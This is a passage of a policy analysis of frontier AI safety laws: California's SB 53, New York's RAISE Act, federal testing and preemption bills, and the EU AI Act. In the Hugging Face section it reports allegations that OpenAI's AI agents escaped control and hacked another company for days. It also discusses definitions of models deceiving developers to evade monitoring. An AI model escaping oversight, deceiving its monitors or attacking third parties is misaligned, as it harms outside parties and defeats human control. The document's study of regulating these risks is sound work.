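California's first attempt was much stricter. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Its aim was to prevent "critical harms" such as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. It would have imposed these duties on developers:

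- Before training, write a safety protocol and build in "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", in the wording quoted by Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*.
- Before release, assess whether the model could cause or help to cause a critical harm, and keep it off the market if the risk was unreasonable.
- Every year from 2026, hire an independent auditor to check compliance.

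The legislature passed the bill in August 2024 over the opposition of OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley. Critics objected to the shutdown requirement, the new liability for harm done by AI, and a duty on cloud companies to verify their customers' identities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, quoted by The Hill, he wrote that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. This is a fair objection to compute thresholds, but it is a reason to cover more models rather than to veto the bill. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. His two decisions are easier to reconcile if he was also worried about cost, since a badly chosen threshold does less damage in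 a law about publishing documents than in one that can keep a model off the market.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

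The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape from control. Under the full text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must:

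1. Publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, the security of model weights and the risks of using its own models internally.
2. Publish a transparency report no later than the release of each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the risk assessments made under the framework, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.
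3. Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses.
4. Report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
5. Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

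The public can read the frameworks and transparency reports, though companies may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but only against large developers, and only the attorney general can sue for the fines. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its release date and intended uses, but the law sets no fine if they don't.

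The law also bars frontier developers from punishing or silencing employees who warn the authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for these warnings and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. If an employee sues and shows that a warning contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway.

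SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed this group in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer outside the safety team who sees a breach of SB 53 can still rely on California's older whistleblower law. The narrow coverage matters most when that engineer sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

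### Whether a developer must test at all

SB 53 does not directly require a developer to run any test. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework, so if it promises there to test whether its models can help with biological weapons, it is legally bound to do so. But the company chooses its own tests and thresholds, as under the Seoul commitments. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee said the bill prescribes no particular standards and requires developers only to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks.

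The enacted text is slightly stricter than that description. It requires the framework to describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities, without the word "whether". The attorney general could therefore argue that a framework with no thresholds or assessments is invalid. Even if a court agreed, a company could satisfy the requirement with very modest tests.

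The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The law does not make release depend on the results, and the company can decide without an official's approval.

### A company with a weak framework

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. According to its framework, a model poses a catastrophic biological risk only if it can plan and carry out an attack with no human help. To test for this, one employee will ask the model 50 questions from a published exam. The company will not use outside testers, and its head of product will decide whether to release the model.

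The employee runs the test and finds the model below the threshold, and the company publishes that result with the model. A month later, university researchers show that the model can guide a novice through the hardest step in making a pathogen. The company has probably complied with SB 53, because it published a framework on all ten subjects, followed it and summarised the results. The attorney general could accuse it of misleading the public, but the law protects statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

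If the employee had skipped the test, the company would have broken the law and faced a fine of at most $1 million, or 0.05 percent of its revenue. A rival that promised a month of outside red-teaming and stopped after three weeks would also have broken the law, even though it had tested its model far more thoroughly. SB 53 therefore gives companies a reason to make only modest promises.

A company can also weaken its framework later. It has 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it, so it could release a model before outsiders see the new text. The model's transparency report might reveal the change, however.

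Defenders of the law can answer that customers, journalists and legislators can now compare the weak framework with stronger ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason to keep particular benchmarks out of a statute, but a weaker one for leaving out a general duty to test competently, since legislators could have included that duty without naming a benchmark.

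### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments, which bring the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026.

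The ban on risky releases is gone from the amended act. The final version also leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection and sets lower fines than the original, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York uses California's thresholds for compute and revenue and the same definition of catastrophic risk, but the official text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, differs in several ways:

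| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act as amended (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes the company's approach to ten subjects | Describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of concluding, or having good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
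| Whistleblower protection | For employees who handle safety risks | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First official summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's name, addresses, main owners and contacts. This registration requirement is a little like licensing, but the act gives the office no power to reject a statement because a model failed a test. A company that does not file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day plus its unpaid share of the office's costs.

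New York's office may matter more than the registration because it can write rules to implement the act and require companies to report or publish more. For instance, it could define "in detail", which would make a framework like the one in the example harder to defend. It is doubtful that the office could use this power to require particular tests, since the act describes the extra requirements as reporting and publication requirements.

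### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of incident reporting

SB 53 did not cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an early test of the law. California officials said the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

The definition of a critical safety incident explains why. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a cyberattack counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is injured, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. Agents can therefore attack another company for days without the developer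 having to tell the state. New York copied the definition, so its 72-hour deadline would not have helped.

Wiener told Pho that California should have kept his original, stronger approach. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted legislators to amend the framework "to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). OpenAI may have learned from the attack, though it also had an interest in seeming cooperative, and stricter rules would bind its competitors too.

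California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that they had escaped. He also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

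The head of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. They suit Bonta's aims better in one respect, because SB 53 provides for fines and he also wants an injunction and an order to end the alleged nuisance. The case suggests that a state may be able to act against unsafe testing without a special AI law, but only after the damage has happened.

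There are no official figures yet on how well companies have complied with SB 53. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report on putting the law into practice (Ziosi et al., 2026), recommends that California ensure companies report enough about serious incidents and build its own capacity to evaluate models. It defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. The Hugging Face case weakens that defence, because the reporting rule missed the kind of evidence that legislators most needed.

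### Other states and California's next bills

Illinois has also enacted a frontier law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts and describes an emerging consensus on published frameworks. This approach has some support in both parties, since a Republican introduced the Michigan bill.

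On 7 December 2026, California legislators proposed going much further. Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed and endorsed two of the new bills in *RTFB*. AB 1, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would build on SB 53. SB 27, by Josh Becker, would limit how much computing power companies devote to AI research and development, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for AI research. A third bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported that legislators also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the leading developers. None of these proposals is law, and the final versions may be very different.

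### The federal effort to override state laws

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, most simply through a statute passed by Congress. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to include a 10-year ban on state AI regulation in the budget bill. PYMNTS (2025) reported that California and New York were then working on their frontier bills. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban, and a second attempt in Congress failed later that year.

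President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes that Trump wanted to avoid "50 discordant" state standards. The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous and withhold some broadband funding from states that had them.

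The order did not cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC argues no president or agency can do so, and that it has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since the order. EPIC is right about the president acting alone. An agency's regulation can override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency the power to do so, and Congress has not clearly given any agency that power over frontier models. The task force therefore has to persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

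The Justice Department joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. The department's equal-protection argument would be hard to use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither law requires developers to correct differences between demographic groups.

A more likely objection is based on the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade between states. Courts have inferred from this clause that states may not discriminate against businesses elsewhere or burden interstate trade far more than the local benefits justify. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, argued that proposals in California and New York risked violating these limits because their costs would fall largely outside those states. Both work for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

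The Commerce Clause argument looks weak against the laws that the two states eventually passed. SB 53 treats developers in California the same as those elsewhere, and several companies were already publishing safety frameworks when it passed. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California rule on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers outside the state. New York also reduced its legal risk by limiting the RAISE Act to models developed, deployed or operating in the state.

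The administration still wants Congress to override state AI rules. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal law that would do so, and it cited laws such as the RAISE Act to justify the plan, according to *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026). In June a House Republican and a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

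In early December, SB 53 remained in force, and the RAISE Act was less than a month from taking effect. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the differences between states to continue but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard. If it does, SB 53 would give way wherever federal law pre-empts it, without California having to repeal anything.

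### One national rule or state action

Adam Thierer of R Street argued to Congress for a national rule (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). He counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. He argued that a confusing and costly patchwork of state laws would weaken the United States in its competition with China, and that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation".

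Frontier developers face a smaller problem than the number of bills suggests. Most bills never pass, and many concern other subjects, such as chatbots or hiring. The California and New York frontier laws are so similar that one framework could probably satisfy both, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours would normally meet California's 15-day deadline as well. California itself favors uniform rules within its borders, since SB 53 stops cities and counties from making their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models.

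Thierer's point about who decides is stronger. A developer will rarely build a separate model for one state, so the strictest large state can set the rule for everyone. SB 53 requires some extra documents, but SB 27, if California passed it, could slow research at the country's leading AI companies. That would affect national defence and the economy, and voters in other states would have had no say. The federal government also has classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and specialists who can test for them, while a state emergency services office has neither.

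Supporters of state action reply that there is no national rule to choose over the state laws. The Carnegie Endowment counts California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions with the greatest capacity to bind frontier developers, and the federal government has largely declined to use that capacity. States can also try different approaches, and Congress can copy what works. For example, it will soon be possible to compare New York's law, with its shorter deadline and power to write rules, with California's.

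Much therefore depends on what Congress would replace the state laws with. A federal statute with competent testing, incident reports and a capable regulator would make SB 53 largely unnecessary, and many of SB 53's supporters might accept it as a replacement. A ban on state rules with no federal replacement would remove the legal duty to follow a published safety framework and leave developers with only the Joint Commitment, which carries no penalty.

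## Bills in Congress that would make testing compulsory

As of 4 December 2026, no federal law required developers to test frontier models. Three serious proposals in Congress would require testing, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model. In mid-2025, Congress was arguing about whether to stop the states from regulating AI.

### From government tests to private audits

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill sets no passing score, so a company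 that cooperated could still release a model that did badly in the tests.

That autumn, Daniel Ho of Stanford University warned that testing before release "is important, but it is not enough", according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. He wanted lawmakers to add reporting of harmful incidents so that officials could also learn from what happened after release.

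The next major proposal relied on private auditors. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of almost 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, much as in California. They would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. California's law has no check on the quality of a framework. The draft also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times its current budget.

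In return, the draft would have overridden state laws aimed specifically at AI development for three years. Much of the criticism concerned this trade. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought its pre-emption clause made it harmful overall. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected instead that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

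### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Obernolte and Trahan turned the safety part of their draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July with four colleagues from both parties. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tier below:

1. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to, must publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
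2. A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year.
3. A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also retain an independent verification organisation to assess its safeguards continuously.

The spending test would cover some companies that California's law treats as small. A start-up that had earned $200 million and spent $3 billion on AI would fall below California's revenue threshold of $500 million, but it would be in the FRONTIER Act's second tier, which would require a framework and an annual audit. Only the third tier would require someone outside the company to judge whether its models were too dangerous.

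The standard for this judgment is also loose. The auditor asks whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Suppose the auditor estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 1,000 people. The expected loss is 0.1 deaths, so a model that helped doctors save one life would pass. Most useful models would pass this test unless the auditor gave extra weight to disasters. Nobody can be very confident in an estimate of the chance that a model will contribute to such an attack.

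The Commerce Secretary could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk roughly as California does. An auditor that found such a risk would have three days to refer the matter to the Secretary, who could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million for breaking the bill's other rules.

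These orders would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would limit the kind of power that Commerce used against Anthropic in June, but the limit would depend on the reason officials give. Lutnick's letter cited possible use by foreign military intelligence, which a future Secretary might argue is a separate ground for restricting a model.

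The July bill narrowed the June draft's pre-emption so that it would block only new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the clause's targets, although the word "new" suggests that existing laws would survive. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, pointed out that states would generally keep their authority over how people deploy and use AI.

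### Other proposals from the summer and autumn

The attack on Hugging Face prompted a more direct bill in the same week. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considered too dangerous. Companies would have to build the technical means to do so, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

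In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would create a duty of care (a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state AI laws. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

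Anthropic also circulated a confidential draft, which Politico published in October. The draft would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale set in California's law. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from the companies they examined, as long as it did not depend on the results. An Anthropic spokesperson called these "sensible policies".

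Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might even make a dangerous release legally harder to stop. That is plausible if the draft's conditions would replace the broad powers officials used in June, though a company that lost two models to those powers has good reason to want them narrowed.

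### The three proposals of December 2026

Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act in November. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, and considered SAFE the strongest.

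| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
| Models covered | Frontier models; in the July version, those above 10²⁶ operations | Frontier models | Advanced AI models |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators based inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
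| Approval before release | Not required | No licence, but models must meet federal safety standards | Required |
| Power to block | Commerce Department; in the July version, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Commerce Secretary, if a release seems unacceptably dangerous | Commerce Department, by withholding approval |
| Internal use | In the July version, emergency orders could restrict it | Government tests before internal deployment | Approval rule concerns release |
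| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The last row shows the biggest political change since June. The Great American AI Act offered pre-emption in exchange for federal rules, while the new bills offer the rules without pre-emption. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Sara Jacobs called the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Maloy, who represents Utah, also said that it left room for her state to set its own safeguards.

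SAFE is the only one of the three bills that would send government testers into companies before the companies use a model internally. The model in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased, so a rule that applied only at release would have taken effect too late. Testing can also cause such incidents, as the British institute found that summer, so government evaluators would need well-isolated systems of their own.

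The SAFE draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Hugging Face would have had a clear claim against OpenAI under such a rule. The sponsors' outline adds civil penalties for violations. The July version of the FRONTIER Act relied on fines and, for wilful breaches of an emergency order, criminal charges.

### Limits on how fast AI may improve

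The most unusual part of the SAFE draft deals with recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. CAISI could require a company to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" of its models, or on the inputs to their development. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

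A limit on capabilities might use a scale like the one CAISI applied to DeepSeek's model, on which every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The limit could, for example, bar a company from using a new model internally if it scored more than 100 points above one from six months earlier. A 100-point gain multiplies the odds by about 1.7, so if the old model solved a task half the time, the new one could solve it about 63 percent of the time without exceeding the limit.

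Such a limit would be hard to enforce because a company can't measure a model's capabilities before training it and would have a reason to make the model score badly. Inputs, such as computing power or the share of research that AI agents do unsupervised, are easier to check in advance. But a better training method could produce a large jump in capability from the same inputs, which is one reason compute is an unreliable guide to danger.

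Under the draft, the companies would specify the bounds, so its effect would depend largely on whether CAISI could reject generous ones. Opponents could also argue that limiting American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. Some people in the industry had asked for something similar, though through an international effort. According to the office of George Whitesides, a House Democrat, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July asking the US government to help develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Whitesides responded with a milder bill that would have CAISI track how much AI contributes to building new AI and let it request figures from the companies.

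### The 18-month wait

The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as SAFE became law. Most other measures would start 18 months later. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, companies would not face most of the new duties until September 2028. In early 2026 the leading companies released six models in three months. At that pace, they would release 36 during the 18-month wait.

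CAISI would need some of that time to hire evaluators and write standards, since it has a small budget and no experience of running a compulsory programme. The July FRONTIER Act set a shorter deadline, giving officials 180 days to write its main rules, including the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Congress could also introduce the duties in stages. Companies already publish frameworks and report some incidents in California, so there is little reason to delay those duties as long as the inspections.

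### Licensing or emergency orders

The choice between licensing and emergency orders matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose testers see a 20 percent chance that a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, and need two more months to find out. Under MONITOR's approval rule, the company would have to wait. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary would have to show that a catastrophic risk was present or impending to issue an emergency order. A 20 percent chance might not meet that standard, and the company could release the model before testing was finished.

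Supporters of licensing want the company to bear the burden of proof because it built the model and knows the most about it. Opponents answer that harmless models, the large majority, would have to wait for a licence too. Officials could also use their control over a company's income to demand political favours, as the James Madison Institute feared. A statute can reduce this danger with published criteria, deadlines and appeals. The informal system that grew up around Order 14409 lacks those protections. Hashim and colleagues regard MONITOR as formalising that system.

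Licensing is an old idea in this field. OpenAI openly supported it in 2023, before opinion shifted towards published safety frameworks, as CSIS recalls.

A licensing system would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on an earlier blueprint for federal rules, warns that a requirement to pass a government check is only as effective as CAISI's ability to carry it out. CAISI took about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. If companies submitted two models a month, reviews of that length would require two teams, and a thorough review would take longer. An understaffed office would have to delay companies or approve models it had barely examined.

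The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar weakness, even without licensing. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, pointed out that a single line in the definitions created the under secretary who would write the rules and license and oversee the auditors. The June draft had at least authorised money and higher pay for technical experts.

### Government or private testers

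Private auditors are attractive partly because the government would not have to employ them all. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued for a competitive market of verifiers. He argued that fixed rules would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers could keep improving their methods.

Competition might also produce lenient auditors if companies choose and pay them. The FRONTIER Act tried to prevent this in July by requiring auditors to have a government license and ordering a yearly report to Congress on their independence. The June draft would have protected auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited, but the summary of the July bill lists no such protection. This protection would give auditors less to lose by missing a fault, but without it few firms might be willing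 to audit a frontier model.

The Institute for Security and Technology noted that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing might be quicker to set up and more independent than a new auditing industry. This is a good argument while the number stays small, and government specialists can use classified knowledge that private firms lack. But the argument depends on officials being independent of the White House, which has taken more control of CAISI.

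In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposed using both government and outside testers. A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether models can help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise, while outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). This division would reserve the government's scarce specialists for the tests that most need secrecy.

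### Open-weight models and small developers

An auditor with 72 hours to report a danger would probably report it too late to stop people from downloading an open-weight model. Approval before release therefore has the greatest advantage for these models. It could also do the most harm there, because officials might reject any model whose safeguards users could remove, which would rule out most capable open models. Chinese developers could keep publishing theirs, and Americans could still download them.

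Cantwell's framework says that federal standards should cover open-source models, which the White House reportedly left out of its voluntary framework. Leaving them out would give a developer an easy way to avoid testing.

Obernolte's office argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill's tiers would spare smaller developers. An audit costs a start-up a larger share of its income than it costs Google, and a heavy fixed cost could protect the biggest companies from competition. The objection to sparing smaller developers is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue. SAFE and MONITOR would need similar exemptions, or help with the cost, to avoid burdening small developers, and a criterion based on capabilities to avoid exempting dangerous models.

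### Prospects after the November elections

Eleven AI bills passed committee between the start of summer and mid-September, but none had reached the House floor by then (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, was still in committee that month, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page. Any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

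Democrats will then control both chambers, which makes hearings and committee votes on these bills more likely. Cantwell had been expected to return as chair of the Commerce Committee if her party won the Senate. Her six-point framework, which is not yet a bill, would have NIST set standards for frontier models, with continuous testing by government and outside groups, independent audits and compulsory incident reports. Companies would also have to report unsafe recursive self-improvement. The aide said penalties could be civil or criminal but were still open to negotiation. The framework goes further than a bill for voluntary testing standards that Cantwell co-sponsored earlier in 2026.

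Democrats can't pass a compulsory testing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Trump opposes federal testing legislation, and the White House favours voluntary standards and self-regulation. SAFE has one Republican sponsor. Obernolte is not formally backing the revised FRONTIER Act, although Trahan says they are still talking. Republican Senator Ted Cruz wants a role for "independent judges" of AI safety, which could fit a system of private auditors, but he also wants a federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws.

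Pre-emption is therefore the obvious concession for Democrats to offer for Republican votes, but none of the three December proposals includes it. A compromise might override state rules only where a federal rule at least as strict had taken effect. States would then keep their laws during SAFE's 18-month wait, and companies would eventually get the single standard they have asked for.

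## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union already has the compulsory testing that Congress is debating. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Separate rules cover AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing, but most of these will not apply until December 2027. The European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, which has had the power to do so since 2 August 2026. As of 6 December, the only enforcement power it was publicly known to have used was the power to request information.

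### Models with systemic risk

The Act divides general-purpose models into two levels. According to the law firm Steptoe, the AI Office considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The official text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers, the developers that put such models on the market, to document how they trained and tested the models, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content.

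The Act requires risk testing only for models with systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to carry this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts.

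A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Since a company can estimate training compute in advance, it may have to give notice before training begins. The provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but the Commission decides.

Developers of free and open-source models do not have to produce most of the documentation unless the model carries systemic risk. The EU is therefore stricter with powerful open-weight models than the White House, whose voluntary framework reportedly excludes them.

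### The four duties in Article 55

Providers of models with systemic risk have four further duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, a reproduction of the law:

1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming), and document the results.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks, whether they come from the model's development, its release or its use.
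3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible fixes.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

The duty to run adversarial tests goes further than SB 53, which only requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has written. Under the AI Act, a company that ran no adversarial tests would break the law even if its framework didn't require any. But Article 55 does not specify which tests to run or what results a model must achieve. The provider does the testing and does not need approval to release the model.

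### One model's path through the code of practice

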